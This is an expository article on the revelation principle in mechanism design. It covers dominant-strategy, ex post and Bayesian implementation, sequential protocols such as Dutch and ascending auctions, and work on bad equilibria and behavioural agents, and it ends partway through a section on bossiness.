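# The Revelation Principle and Its Limits: Implementing Social Choice Functions Through Sequential Protocols

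## Social choice functions, mechanisms and what the revelation principle says

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to write rules for a group of people when each of them knows something the rule-writer does not. Typical cases are auctions, elections and matching students to schools. The revelation principle is one of the field's basic theorems. Roughly, if a set of rules leads self-interested people to a certain result, an organiser can reach the same result by asking them for their private information in a way that gives none of them a reason to lie. Researchers worked this out in the 1970s, and much of the later theory of auctions, regulation and public goods rests on it.

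The theorem describes a procedure in which everybody reports at once. In many real procedures, people act in turn. For example, an auctioneer calls out rising prices, and each bidder hears who is still in. We also need the theorem's vocabulary to ask whether honesty remains the best course when people act in turn, and whether a good choice of order can make honesty easier to recognise as best.

### Types, outcomes and rules

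Suppose an organiser has one painting to give to either Ann or Ben. Only Ann knows the most she would pay for it, and only Ben knows the most he would pay. Each person's maximum is their *type*. More generally, a type is an agent's private information, usually what the agent wants and how much.

In this example, an outcome specifies who gets the painting and what each bidder pays. A *social choice function* assigns one outcome to every profile of types, where a profile lists one type for each agent. The organiser might favour the function that gives the painting to the bidder who values it more and charges the winner the loser's value. If the painting is worth 40 dollars to Ann and 30 to Ben, Ann gets it and pays 30. If the types were public, the organiser could simply apply the function. But agents who realise how the organiser will use their information may have an incentive to misrepresent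 it, as Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979) explain in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*.

The organiser needs a *mechanism*, which consists of the actions open to each agent and a rule that turns the actions taken into an outcome. Leonid Hurwicz, the economist who founded the field, pictured each agent setting dials on a console, with everyone's settings together determining who gets what. The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, called the same object a "game form", "a game without utilities attached to outcomes". Separating the rules from the utilities is useful because the organiser chooses the rules without knowing what the agents want. The same auction rules produce a different game for each pair of bidders who might turn up.

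In a *direct mechanism*, all agents report a type at the same time and the organiser applies the social choice function to the reports. For the function above, the direct mechanism is the sealed second-price auction, in which both bidders submit a bid and the higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid. William Vickrey introduced this auction to economics in 1961, but sellers of postage stamps were using it as early as 1893 (Li 2024, *Designing Simple Mechanisms*).

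Participants in a direct mechanism need not report truthfully. If the organiser charged the winner her own reported value, an honest winner would gain nothing by winning, so both bidders would have reason to report less than their true values.

### Acting in turn

A *sequential protocol* is a mechanism played as a *game tree*. Each branching point belongs to one agent, the branches are the actions that agent can take there, and every path ends in an outcome. In an ascending auction, for example, the organiser names a price of 1 dollar, asks Ann and then Ben whether they stay in, then raises the price by a dollar and asks again. When one bidder quits, the other buys the painting at the current price.

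An *information set* is a collection of points in the tree that the agent about to act cannot tell apart. In the ascending auction Ann hears every earlier answer, so each of her information sets contains a single point. A game tree can also represent simultaneous action, as in a sealed auction, by having agents act in sequence without seeing earlier moves. If Ann writes her bid first and Ben second, with bids in whole dollars from 0 to 100, Ben could be acting at any of 101 points, one for each bid Ann could have written. All 101 belong to one information set because he has not seen her bid.

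If the organiser reads Ann's bid aloud before Ben writes his, that one information set splits into 101. The rule that turns bids into an outcome stays the same, but the number of plans available to Ben rises from 101 in the sealed version to 101 to the power of 101, because he can now choose a separate bid for each one Ann might make.

Here, a *plan* specifies what an agent would do at each of her information sets, and a *strategy* assigns a plan to each type she might have. In the sealed auction, "bid 40" is a plan, and "bid whatever the painting is worth to you" is a strategy.

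### Three standards of equilibrium

The organiser needs a standard for when a strategy is good enough that an agent can be expected to follow it. Three standards are common, and they differ in how much an agent must know or guess about the other agents.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be Ann's and Ben's types, s₁ and s₂ their plans, and σ₁ and σ₂ their strategies, so that σ₁(θ₁) is the plan Ann's strategy assigns to type θ₁. Let g(s₁, s₂) be the outcome when they carry out these plans, and u₁(x, θ₁) Ann's welfare from outcome x when her type is θ₁. The conditions below are stated for Ann. Ben's are the same with the roles exchanged. With more than two agents, "Ben" stands for everyone else.

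A strategy is *dominant* if it does at least as well as any other whatever the other agents do. For every type θ₁, every alternative plan s₁ and every plan s₂ of Ben's,

u₁(g(σ₁(θ₁), s₂), θ₁) ≥ u₁(g(s₁, s₂), θ₁).

Economists call a social choice function *strategy-proof* if its direct mechanism makes honesty a dominant strategy. The second-price function meets this standard. Suppose the painting is worth 40 to Ann, and compare her gain from an honest bid with her gain from bidding 10 too much or 10 too little:

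| Ben's bid | Ann bids 40 (honest) | Ann bids 50 | Ann bids 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 35 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 45 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ann never does better with a false bid than with an honest one. Her bid affects only whether she wins, because Ben's bid sets the price. Raising her bid from 40 to 50 changes the result only if Ben has bid between 40 and 50, and then she pays more than the painting is worth to her. Lowering it to 30 changes the result only if Ben has bid between 30 and 40, and then she loses a painting she could have bought for less than it is worth to her. The same reasoning applies to any value and any false bid, even when a coin toss settles ties. Vickrey saw the practical appeal of letting a bidder concentrate on what the article is worth to her without having to speculate about her rivals.

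In an *ex post equilibrium* each agent's strategy is best for every profile of types, provided the others follow theirs. For every θ₁, θ₂ and s₁,

u₁(g(σ₁(θ₁), σ₂(θ₂)), θ₁) ≥ u₁(g(s₁, σ₂(θ₂)), θ₁).

Here σ₂(θ₂) replaces the arbitrary plan s₂. Ann's strategy now has to do well only against what Ben's strategy prescribes for each of his possible types, rather than against everything he could do. She still needs no opinion about which type he has, and she would not regret her choice if she learned it afterwards.

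*Bayesian Nash equilibrium* asks less again. Each agent's strategy must be best on average, given her beliefs about the others' types and provided they follow their strategies. With E₁ for the average over Ben's types, weighted by the beliefs Ann holds when her own type is θ₁, the condition for every θ₁ and s₁ is

E₁ u₁(g(σ₁(θ₁), σ₂(θ₂)), θ₁) ≥ E₁ u₁(g(s₁, σ₂(θ₂)), θ₁).

A sealed first-price auction, in which the higher bidder wins and pays her own bid, shows the difference. Suppose each bidder believes that the other's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, whatever her own value. Then both bidding half their value is an equilibrium. If Ben does so, his bids are spread evenly between 0 and 50, so a bid of b from Ann wins with probability b/50. Her expected gain is (θ₁ − b) × b/50, which is largest at b = θ₁/2. With a value of 60, she expects to gain 18 from a bid of 30,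 but only 16 from a bid of 20 or 40. The equilibrium is not ex post, however. If Ben's value is 20, he bids 10, and Ann pays 30 for a painting she could have won with a bid of 11.

A profile of dominant strategies is always an ex post equilibrium, and an ex post equilibrium is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium whatever the agents believe. Conversely, Dasgupta and colleagues proved that if honesty in a direct mechanism is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium under all possible beliefs, it is a dominant strategy. Suppose it were not dominant. Then some type of Ann would gain by lying when Ben makes a particular report. If she is certain that Ben has the type named in that report and will report it truthfully, she prefers to lie, so honesty is not a Bayesian Nash equilibrium under that belief. An organiser who wants honesty to be an equilibrium without knowing what the agents believe about one another therefore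 needs it to be a dominant strategy.

### The principle and its proof

The revelation principle can now be put exactly. Suppose that in some mechanism with outcome rule g, the strategies σ₁ and σ₂ form an equilibrium by one of the three standards, and that for every profile of types they produce the outcome which the social choice function f prescribes:

f(θ₁, θ₂) = g(σ₁(θ₁), σ₂(θ₂)).

If a mechanism implements f in equilibrium, then truthful reporting is an equilibrium of the same kind in the direct mechanism for f, with the same outcomes. The original mechanism can be arbitrarily complex, with many rounds and actions that look nothing like reports of a type.

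The proof is a construction followed by a check.

1. The organiser asks Ann and Ben for their types and receives reports r₁ and r₂, true or false.
2. The organiser works out the plans that the old equilibrium strategies assign to those reports, σ₁(r₁) and σ₂(r₂), and carries them out on the agents' behalf.
3. The old outcome rule turns these plans into g(σ₁(r₁), σ₂(r₂)), which by the equation above equals f(r₁, r₂). The procedure is thus the direct mechanism for f, and honest reports give the outcome of the old equilibrium.
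4. Suppose now that Ann, whose type is θ₁, would gain by reporting r₁ while Ben is honest. The false report makes the organiser carry out σ₁(r₁) for her in place of σ₁(θ₁). But σ₁(r₁) was one of the plans open to her in the old mechanism, and Ben's side of the game is exactly as it was. She could have gained there by switching to it, and so σ₁ was not an equilibrium strategy after all.

Only the last step depends on the equilibrium concept. In the ex post case, "gain" means a gain against a particular type of Ben, and in the Bayesian case it means an average gain over his types. Under dominance, Ann must not gain by lying even when Ben lies. Whatever Ben reports, the organiser carries out some plan σ₂(r₂) for him, and the dominance inequality in the original mechanism already holds for every plan available to him.

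In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) sums up the argument by saying that in equilibrium "nobody can gain by lying to himself". The organiser acts as an agent's faithful deputy and already intends to do what is best for that agent, so lying to the organiser only leads to a worse choice on the agent's behalf.

In the direct counterpart of the first-price auction, the organiser halves both reports, gives the painting to the higher bidder and charges the winner half of what she reported. Ann, whose value is 60, expects a gain of 18 if she reports truthfully. Reporting 40 or 80 has the same result as bidding 20 or 40 in the original auction, which gave her an expected gain of 16. The rule now includes the shading that she used to do herself. To build this rule, the organiser has to know what the bidders believe about each other, because the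 factor of one half comes from those beliefs. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore assume this knowledge in their Bayesian version, but the organiser doesn't need it in the dominant-strategy version.

Much of the theorem's value is in showing which functions cannot be implemented. If honesty is not an equilibrium of the direct mechanism for f, then no mechanism has an equilibrium of the same type that yields f. The theorem also helps in searching for the best mechanism for a given purpose, such as maximising a seller's revenue. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey of the field for that year's economics prize, explains that researchers usually find the best direct mechanism, which is a well-defined mathematical problem, and then "translate back" to a more realistic institution.

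### Where it came from

Gibbard gave the first version of the revelation principle as a step towards a theorem about voting. He wanted to show that every non-trivial deterministic voting system sometimes rewards a voter for misrepresenting her preferences. To do this, he considered game forms in which every player has a dominant strategy whatever her preferences. *Allan Gibbard* (Vlek, 2009) describes how he picked a dominant strategy for each preference ordering of each player and composed these choices with the outcome rule. The composition maps preferences directly to outcomes, as a voting scheme does. He then showed that with three or more possible outcomes, one player must be a dictator.

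Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin turned the composition into a general theorem for dominant strategies and proved the counterpart for Bayesian equilibrium. Roger Myerson independently reached the Bayesian version in *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem* (1977), a working paper published as a journal article in 1979. Bengt Holmström, Robert Rosenthal, and Milton Harris with Robert Townsend also reached it independently. Myerson later extended the principle to agents who also take unobservable actions. In that setting, a trustworthy mediator collects confidential reports and privately recommends an action to each agent, and in equilibrium the agents report honestly and follow the recommendations.

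The theorem does not hold for every account of how people behave. Dasgupta and colleagues also examined cautious agents, who choose the plan whose worst possible outcome is best, and gave an example in which a mechanism implements a social choice rule for such agents although no direct mechanism can do so truthfully. They found a similar failure when agents hold beliefs about the messages others will send rather than about their types, because those beliefs can change with the mechanism and step 4 of the proof requires them to stay fixed.

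### One good equilibrium, or only good ones

The proof carries one equilibrium over from the old mechanism to the new one, but other equilibria may also exist. Economists therefore distinguish *partial implementation*, where some equilibrium of the mechanism gives the desired outcome, from *full implementation*, where every equilibrium does. The revelation principle concerns partial implementation.

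Even the second-price auction has a bad equilibrium. Suppose no value exceeds 100, Ann always bids 100 and Ben always bids 0. Ann gets the painting free, and Ben could win only by paying at least 100, so neither can do better by changing their bid. These strategies form an ex post equilibrium in which Ann gets the painting even when Ben values it far more. However, neither strategy is dominant. When bids can be any amount, honest bidding is the only dominant strategy, so the auction fully implements its function in dominant strategies but only partially under the two weaker standards.

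Moving to the direct mechanism can create bad equilibria. Dasgupta and colleagues constructed a case with two agents, two types each and three actions each, in which all combinations of dominant strategies lead to acceptable outcomes. The direct mechanism keeps only two actions per agent, one for each type. A certain lie did worse than the truth only against actions that were discarded. Without those actions, the lie is also dominant, and if both agents tell it, they reach an outcome that the rule excludes. The example depends on agents being indifferent between some outcomes. If no agent is ever indifferent, the problem cannot arise in dominant strategies. Dasgupta and colleagues also suggest that people who lose nothing by telling the truth may well tell it.

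### What the proof assumes

The proof relies on four assumptions, each of which can fail in practice:

- Every agent can send any report, whatever her true type, and no report costs her anything to send, which rules out mechanisms with too few messages to name every type.
- The organiser keeps to the announced rule after seeing the reports, even if some other outcome would then suit the organiser better.
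- The agents play the equilibrium that the designer has in mind.
- The agents' reasoning does not depend on how the organiser presents the game, so that the order of moves matters only through the plans and outcomes it makes possible, whereas under *obvious dominance*, a stricter standard than dominance that Li introduced, the shape of the game tree matters in its own right.

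## Testing whether a function can be implemented at all

An organiser who has chosen a social choice function can first test its direct mechanism on paper by checking a list of inequalities. If any inequality fails, the revelation principle implies that no other mechanism can implement the function either.

### The honesty inequalities

The inequalities are the equilibrium conditions given earlier, applied to the direct mechanism for f. Honesty is a dominant strategy for Ann if, for every true type θ₁, every false report r₁ and every report r₂ of Ben's,

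u₁(f(θ₁, r₂), θ₁) ≥ u₁(f(r₁, r₂), θ₁).

The Bayesian condition is

E₁ u₁(f(θ₁, θ₂), θ₁) ≥ E₁ u₁(f(r₁, θ₂), θ₁).

If Ann and Ben have ten possible types each, the Bayesian test has 90 inequalities per person and the dominance test has 900. As long as Ann's welfare depends only on her own type, the ex post inequalities are the same as the dominance ones, because every report Ben can send is the honest report of some type.

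Some functions are easy to rule out. Suppose Ann's and Ben's values for the painting are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the organiser wants to give it free to whoever values it more. If Ben reports honestly, Ann wins with probability r when she reports r, so her expected gain is rv, where v is her value. She therefore does best to report 1, whatever her value. Given these beliefs, no auction has a Bayesian equilibrium that always gives the painting free to the bidder who values it more, however many rounds it has.

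Now let the winner pay half of the value she reported. Ann's expected gain from reporting r is

r(v − r/2) = v²/2 − (v − r)²/2.

The last term is her expected loss from a false report, and it is zero only when r = v. With a value of 0.8, she expects 0.32 from an honest report and 0.30 from reporting either 0.6 or 1. The rule "the bidder with the higher value wins and pays half that value" therefore passes the Bayesian test.

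This rule fails the dominance test. Suppose Ann's value is 0.8 and Ben reports 0.3. An honest report wins Ann the painting for 0.4, but a report of 0.31 also wins and cuts her payment to 0.155. Since 0.3 could be Ben's true value, honesty is not an ex post equilibrium either. No mechanism implements this rule in dominant strategies or in ex post equilibrium, so an organiser who wants it has to rely on what the bidders believe about each other.

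The rule passes only under those beliefs. Suppose high values are more common, so that each bidder's value falls below r with probability r². Ann's expected gain from reporting r is now r²(v − r/2). If her value is 0.6, she expects to gain 0.108 by reporting honestly and 0.128 by reporting 0.8, so the rule fails. A first-price auction still has an equilibrium under the new beliefs, in which both bidders bid two-thirds of their value, but its direct counterpart now charges the winner two-thirds of the reported value instead of half. *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the auction's own rules stay the same whatever the bidders believe.

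### Two auctions that carry out the rule

The organiser can also get the pay-half rule by running a sealed first-price auction instead of the direct mechanism. In the equilibrium described earlier, which Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham also derive in *Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, both bidders bid half their value, so the one with the higher value wins and pays half that value.

A *Dutch auction* gives the same result by a sequential protocol. The price starts high and falls, and the first bidder to stop the clock buys at the price showing. Ann's strategy is a stopping price for each value she might have. While she waits, she learns that Ben's value is not high enough for him to have stopped the clock already. This gives her no reason to revise her plan, because she chose each stopping price for the case where Ben had not stopped the clock first.

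Ann has no reason to change her planned stopping price as the clock falls. Suppose Ben stops at half his value and the clock has reached p with nobody stopping. Ann then knows that Ben's value is below 2p. If her own value is v and she plans to stop at some lower price b, she wins with probability b/p, and her expected gain is (v − b) × b/p. Since p is the same for every choice of b, the best stopping price is still v/2.

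LibreTexts' *Dutch Auction* gives the intuition with a bidder who plans to bid 400 dollars and sees the clock pass 450. A bid of 400 could win only if the price fell past 450, so the bidder had already allowed for this when choosing it. In both Dutch and first-price auctions, bidders choose their bids before seeing anyone else's. EconPort's *Strategic Equivalence of Auctions* concludes that the same function gives the best bids in the first-price auction and the best stopping prices in the Dutch auction. This equivalence ignores impatience, which leads bidders to stop the clock slightly earlier.

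### Whether acting in turn can rescue a function

In this example, the sequential protocol achieves exactly what the sealed one does. This may not always hold, because sequential protocols reveal information along the way and the organiser can choose how much. If it did always hold, no order of moves could implement a function that failed the test. Xiong (2024), in *Mechanism Design with Sequential-Move Games*, asks whether the best sealed-bid auction, which Myerson derived in 1981, is still the best when the seller may also take bids in sequence.

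For Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the proof of the revelation principle already covers sequential protocols, because it treats a plan for the whole game tree as a single action. Xiong identifies the property of an equilibrium standard that makes this argument work, including for standards that impose a condition at each information set separately. He calls it *additivity*. Take an agent's true type and one false report, and divide the possible states (the profiles of types) into cells. Suppose that, whichever cell the state is in, honesty is at least as good as the lie for an agent who knows the cell. The standard is additive if honesty is then also at least as good for an agent who does not know the cell.

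Xiong proves that, under an additive standard, sequential protocols implement the same functions as simultaneous mechanisms. Sequential protocols can implement everything simultaneous mechanisms can, because a simultaneous mechanism is a sequential protocol in which nobody sees earlier moves. The proof of the converse is as follows.

1. Suppose a sequential protocol implements f. Choose a true type θ for Ann and a false type θ′.
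2. For each type Ben might have, compare the play in which Ann follows her strategy for θ with the play in which she follows her strategy for θ′. Ben's strategy is the same in both, so the two plays coincide until Ann reaches an information set where θ and θ′ act differently. Perhaps she never does, and then the outcome is the same.
3. Sort Ben's types into cells according to the information set at which the two plays part. If they never part, sort his types by the ending that the play reaches.
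4. Where the plays part, the equilibrium condition at that information set makes it at least as good for type θ to follow her own strategy as to imitate θ′. Where they never part, imitation changes nothing. Honesty is therefore at least as good as the lie in every cell.
5. By additivity, honesty is at least as good over all of Ben's types taken together, which is the honesty inequality for the direct mechanism.

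A Dutch auction with a smoothly falling clock illustrates the steps. Suppose Ann's value is 0.8, so she should stop the clock at 0.4, and the lie is to act as if her value were 0.6 and stop it at 0.3. If Ben's value is above 0.8, he stops the clock first and Ann gets nothing either way. If it is below 0.8, the clock reaches 0.4, where Ann's two strategies first differ. She gains 0.4 by stopping there. By waiting for 0.3, she would gain 0.5 with probability 0.75, or 0.375 on average. Ben's value is below 0.8 with probability 0.8, so her overall expected gain is 0.32 from honesty and 0.30 from the lie, the same as in the direct mechanism.

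Xiong applies the theorem to three standards:

- *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium* requires each agent's strategy to be best on average at every information set, given what earlier moves have revealed. It is additive because the average over all states is a weighted sum of the averages within cells. The answer to the question about Myerson's auction is therefore that it remains the best.
- In a *max-min equilibrium*, agents judge a strategy by its result against the worst types the others could have. Look at the cell where honesty does worst. The lie's worst result in that cell is no better, and its worst result overall can only be lower still, so this standard is additive too.
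- *Weak dominance* is the dominance standard of the previous section, applied at each information set. Xiong could not translate it directly into a condition on types. He therefore works with a weaker standard, which compares a type's strategy only with the strategies of the agent's other types, and only against strategies the others would actually use. This weaker standard is additive, and its inequalities for the direct mechanism turn out to be exactly those that make a function strategy-proof.

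The max-min result is consistent with the example of Dasgupta and colleagues, where the revelation principle fails for cautious agents. Those agents guard against every action open to the others. Xiong's agents expect the others to follow their strategies and guard only against the others' possible types, so removing unused actions does not change the worst case.

All three results require *perfect recall*, meaning that agents never forget what they knew or did earlier. Step 3 depends on this because, with perfect recall, the same types of Ann can reach every point in one of her information sets, so a type of Ben's that leads to that information set belongs in only one cell. An agent who has forgotten her own earlier move might be unable to distinguish a point her true type would reach from one that only another type would reach. Her strategy could then be the best choice partly because of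 outcomes that never occur in equilibrium. The social choice function does not determine those outcomes, so the organiser cannot recover them from the direct mechanism. Xiong also assumes that each agent's welfare depends only on her own type and that the game's length is limited.

The theorem concerns which functions some protocol can implement. Even if a direct mechanism passes the test, agents may stop answering honestly when an organiser asks them the mechanism's questions one at a time.

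### Why obvious dominance is different

A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at the first point where an agent might depart from it, the worst result of keeping to it is at least as good as the best result of departing. Obvious dominance is not additive, because the worst and best results may lie in different cells.

Under the second-price rule, the bidder with the higher value wins and pays the other bidder's value. The painting is worth 40 to Ann, and she considers acting as if it were worth 30. Suppose Ben's value is 10, 20, 35 or 45. In an ascending auction, if his value is 10 or 20, he drops out before the price reaches 30, so Ann wins and pays the same price whether or not she is honest. If his value is 35 or 45, the price reaches 30, and Ann stays in if she is honest but quits if she is not.

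| What Ann knows about Ben's value | Worst result of honesty | Best result of the lie | Is honesty obviously better or equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is 10 | 30 | 30 | Yes |
| It is 20 | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| It is 35 or 45 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Nothing | 0 | 30 | No |

Honest bidding meets the standard in every cell but fails it when Ann knows nothing, as in a sealed auction. There, the lie could win the painting for 10, while an honest bid could win nothing. An honest bid would also win for 10 whenever the lie does, but the standard compares the lie's best outcome with honesty's worst instead of comparing them case by case. In the ascending auction, the price is already too high for Ann to win for 10 by the time she has to choose. A function can therefore fail the test for obvious dominance in its direct mechanism and still pass in some sequential protocol. For such standards, Xiong has a separate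 procedure that determines from the function alone whether a suitable protocol exists.

### What a pass leaves open

If a function fails the test, no mechanism can implement it under the standard and beliefs the organiser assumed. Passing shows only that honesty is one equilibrium of the direct mechanism, and the agents might play another. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, investigates how optimistic the organiser must be to ignore that possibility.

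In Whitmeyer's model, the organiser gets a payoff from each equilibrium of a mechanism and values the mechanism using the whole set of payoffs. The valuation must lie between the worst payoff and the best, and it must change only slightly when the payoffs do. For example, an organiser might average the best and worst payoffs. Whitmeyer proves that restricting attention to truthful direct mechanisms is harmless in every environment if and only if the organiser always values a mechanism at its best equilibrium. The "if" part is the classical revelation principle, and Whitmeyer adds the "only if" part, which holds even when types are independent and each agent's welfare depends only on her own type.

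The proof starts from a coordination game. Ann and Ben each have type 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability. The direct mechanism's outcome is the pair of reports. Each agent gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. Both telling the truth is an equilibrium, and so is both lying. The organiser gets, say, 10 when both are honest, 4 when both lie and 1 when only one does. In other equilibria, each agent lies half the time, which gives the organiser an expected payoff of 10/4 + 4/4 + 1/2 = 4. The organiser's possible equilibrium payoffs are therefore 10 and 4.

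Now give each agent a third message, C, and choose the welfare from the new outcomes so that Ann's payoffs are as follows (Ben's are the same with the roles exchanged):

| Ann's message | Ben is honest | Ben lies | Ben sends C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Lie | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −½ | 1 | −½ |

Whatever Ben does, C is better for Ann than lying, and the same is true for Ben, so neither of them lies. When neither lies, telling the truth is better than C. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to report truthfully, and the organiser gets 10 for certain. Having C available removes the bad equilibria even though nobody sends it.

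No direct mechanism can do the same. With two types there are only two reports, and a mechanism that gives the organiser 10 in every state needs both to tell the types apart, so no report is left to serve as C. Apart from relabelling the reports, the original is the only direct mechanism with an equilibrium worth 10, and it also has the bad equilibria. Accepting slightly less than 10 does not help, because a direct mechanism that comes very close to 10 also has equilibria worth about 4. An organiser who averages the best and worst payoffs values the original direct mechanism at 7 and the one with the extra message at 10.

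The theorem covers all environments at once, so it does not show that a given direct mechanism has bad equilibria, but an organiser can check for them case by case. The theorem does imply that anyone who invokes the revelation principle without checking is assuming that the agents will play the organiser's preferred equilibrium.

The organiser needs more optimism if the agents know how likely the various types are and the organiser does not. Suppose Ann has no private type of her own, Ben has type 0 or 1, and Ann and the organiser both want the outcome to match Ben's type. Ben always wants outcome 0. Letting Ann choose the outcome works well because she knows which type is more likely. In a direct mechanism, Ann reports only her type, which tells the organiser nothing, and the organiser cannot get Ben to reveal his. To regard the direct mechanism as equally good, the organiser would have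 to assume that the odds are favourable. Whitmeyer shows that this difficulty disappears if agents can report the odds along with their types, so part of the problem is that "type" was defined too narrowly.

Money offers a way out. Suppose types are independent, each agent's welfare is her own value for the outcome minus what she pays, and the organiser can set payments of any size. Whitmeyer proves that the organiser can then come as close as desired to the payoff from any equilibrium of any mechanism, using a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is honesty. (If agents are free to refuse to take part, the original equilibrium must be one they would accept.)

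The method adds side bets on the reports. If Ann and Ben each have two equally likely types, 0 and 1, Ben pays Ann a fixed sum when their reports match, and Ann pays Ben the same sum when they differ. If Ben is honest, he reports 0 and 1 equally often, so Ann's average gain from the bet is zero whatever she reports, and the bet does not affect her incentive to be honest. If Ben reported 1 more often than 0, Ann would exploit it by reporting 1, and Ben would then want to switch to 0. Large enough bets force each report to occur nearly as often as it would under honesty. Ann cares only about how often Ben sends each report, not about whether it is true, so if she strictly preferred honesty when Ben was honest, she still does. With more types, Whitmeyer pairs up the agents' reports and places a bet on each pair.

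The bets may have to be very large compared with what is at stake, so the result is of limited use when agents have little money or dislike risk. When agents know one another's preferences, games played in stages can also remove bad equilibria.

### Agents who do not maximise expected utility

The agents considered so far either average over the possibilities or look at extreme cases when they face uncertainty. People often do neither, and then the direct mechanism can fail the test even though another mechanism implements the function.

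*Cumulative prospect theory*, a model by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes people who weight outcomes by distorted probabilities. In *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents*, Phade and Anantharam (2021) construct a function for two such agents with three types each. In the direct mechanism, an honest report is worth 5.6993 to an agent of one type, while one particular lie is worth 5.816. The indirect mechanism replaces that type's message with two, and the agent tosses a coin to choose between them. Each message leads to a lottery worth 5.8243 to her, so she no longer wants to lie.

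Reporting her type honestly in the direct mechanism gives her a fifty-fifty blend of those same two lotteries. Someone who maximises expected utility would find a blend of two equally good lotteries exactly as good as either, but this agent finds it worse. The proof of the revelation principle fails at the step where the organiser carries out the agent's plan for her, because the organiser tosses the coin after she reports, so she has to evaluate the blend. Phade and Anantharam repair the principle for Bayesian Nash equilibrium by having the organiser send each agent a private message, such as the result of the coin toss, before asking for her type.

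The failure can also occur without lotteries. Barlo and Dalkıran (2019), in *Behavioral Implementation under Incomplete Information*, consider two people choosing between coal, nuclear and solar energy. In one state, both choose nuclear from all three options but solar when coal is unavailable, because coal acts as a decoy that makes nuclear look better. In a mechanism with three messages each, one person's messages can lead to any of the three options, and she settles on nuclear, as the function requires. The direct mechanism has only two messages each and leaves her with nuclear and solar, so she misreports to get solar. The principle holds if an option chosen from a larger set is always still chosen when some of the other options are removed.

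In a third departure from expected utility, people are unsure of the probabilities and give extra weight to the worst case. Bose and Daripa (2009), in *A Dynamic Mechanism and Surplus Extraction Under Ambiguity*, find that a variation on the Dutch auction lets a seller take almost all the gains from trade with such bidders, which the best sealed auctions cannot do. These bidders judge a choice by a mix of its average and its worst case. Xiong's theorem covers each criterion separately, but the equivalence between sequential and simultaneous mechanisms does not extend to the mixture. An organiser facing such bidders therefore still has reason to look for a sequential protocol when a function fails the direct test.

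## Asking agents in turn: when truthful reporting survives

An organiser with a strategy-proof function can ask everyone for a full type, as in the direct mechanism, but take the reports one at a time and let later agents hear the earlier ones. In *Sequential Preference Revelation in Incomplete Information Settings*, Schummer and Velez (2021) study how this change affects truthful reporting. Electronic forms have made the practice easy. They mention Wake County in North Carolina, where parents can see aggregated information about the school preferences other families have already submitted, and Estonian municipalities that list each family's kindergarten preferences on a public website. Families who mailed paper forms may have done so on different days, but nobody saw anyone else's form, so in effect they all reported at once.

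By the revelation principle, if a sequential protocol has dominant strategies, the direct mechanism for the same function, in which agents report simultaneously, is strategy-proof. The principle does not guarantee the reverse. If agents in a strategy-proof direct mechanism instead report publicly in turn, honesty may no longer be dominant.

### A second-price auction with open bids

The painting is now worth 3 to Ann and 4 to Ben. Ann announces her bid, then Ben announces his, and the higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid. Suppose Ben bids his value unless Ann has already bid more than that, in which case he bids 0. If Ann honestly bids 3, Ben bids 4 and wins, and she gets nothing. If she bids 10, Ben bids 0, and she wins the painting for free.

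Ben's strategy is a best response to every bid he might hear. After a bid of 10, for example, he could win only by paying 10 for something worth 4 to him, and all losing bids are equally good for him.

Ben can follow this strategy only because he hears Ann's bid first. A dominant strategy for Ann must be a best response to every strategy Ben could use, including those that depend on her bid. Bidding truthfully is still best for her against any strategy that ignores her bid, but not against one in which Ben gives up when beaten.

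Ann has no dominant strategy. Whatever she bids, Ben's strategy could be to outbid exactly that bid and to bid 0 after any other, in which case some other bid would have been better for her. Apt and Markakis (2008), in *Optimal Strategies in Sequential Bidding*, show that only the last bidder has a dominant strategy in this auction. Ben bids last, so nobody can react to his bid and honesty remains dominant for him.

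*On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak, 2022) makes the same point with an example that is open to the objection that dominance guards against behaviour nobody would expect. The later bidders bid 9 if the first bidder bids 10, and 0 otherwise. A first bidder with a value of 10 gains 1 from honesty and 10 from a bid of 11, but it is hard to see why anyone would respond to her in this way. Giving up when beaten is more plausible, because a beaten bidder loses nothing by it and may even be acting considerately. Apt and Markakis consider a group that wants to find out who values an object most and has no seller to enrich. There, a beaten bidder who bids low can save the winner money. They propose strategies that differ from honesty, give the object to the same person and can leave the group better off in total, but they judge each strategy only against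 later bidders who ignore what they have heard. If Ann instead expects Ben to be considerate when beaten, she has a reason to overbid.

### What is left of the guarantee

Honesty is still an ex post equilibrium of the open auction. If Ben will report his value whatever he hears, Ann's choice is the same as in the sealed auction, and honesty is best for her. More generally, Schummer and Velez prove that for any strategy-proof function, order of reporting and prior beliefs about types, honest reporting by everyone is a *sequential equilibrium*. This is a stricter form of perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which the agents' beliefs must be ones that could arise if everyone made rare mistakes.

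The open protocol therefore still partially implements the function. But Ann now has to trust Ben to be honest even when he gains nothing from it, whereas in the sealed auction she did not need to think about him.

Some papers blur this distinction. *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016), for example, calls a mechanism "truthful" if honesty is an ex post equilibrium, which is all the open auction offers. Dobzinski and colleagues point out that an organiser can always turn such a protocol into one with dominant strategies by collecting complete reports simultaneously, although this can require exponentially more communication.

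### Bossiness

Once Ann has bid 10, Ben gets nothing whether he bids 4 or 0, but his bid determines whether she pays 4 or 0. Economists call a function *bossy* if an agent can change her report in a way that affects someone else's welfare but not her own, and *non-bossy* if no agent can do this.

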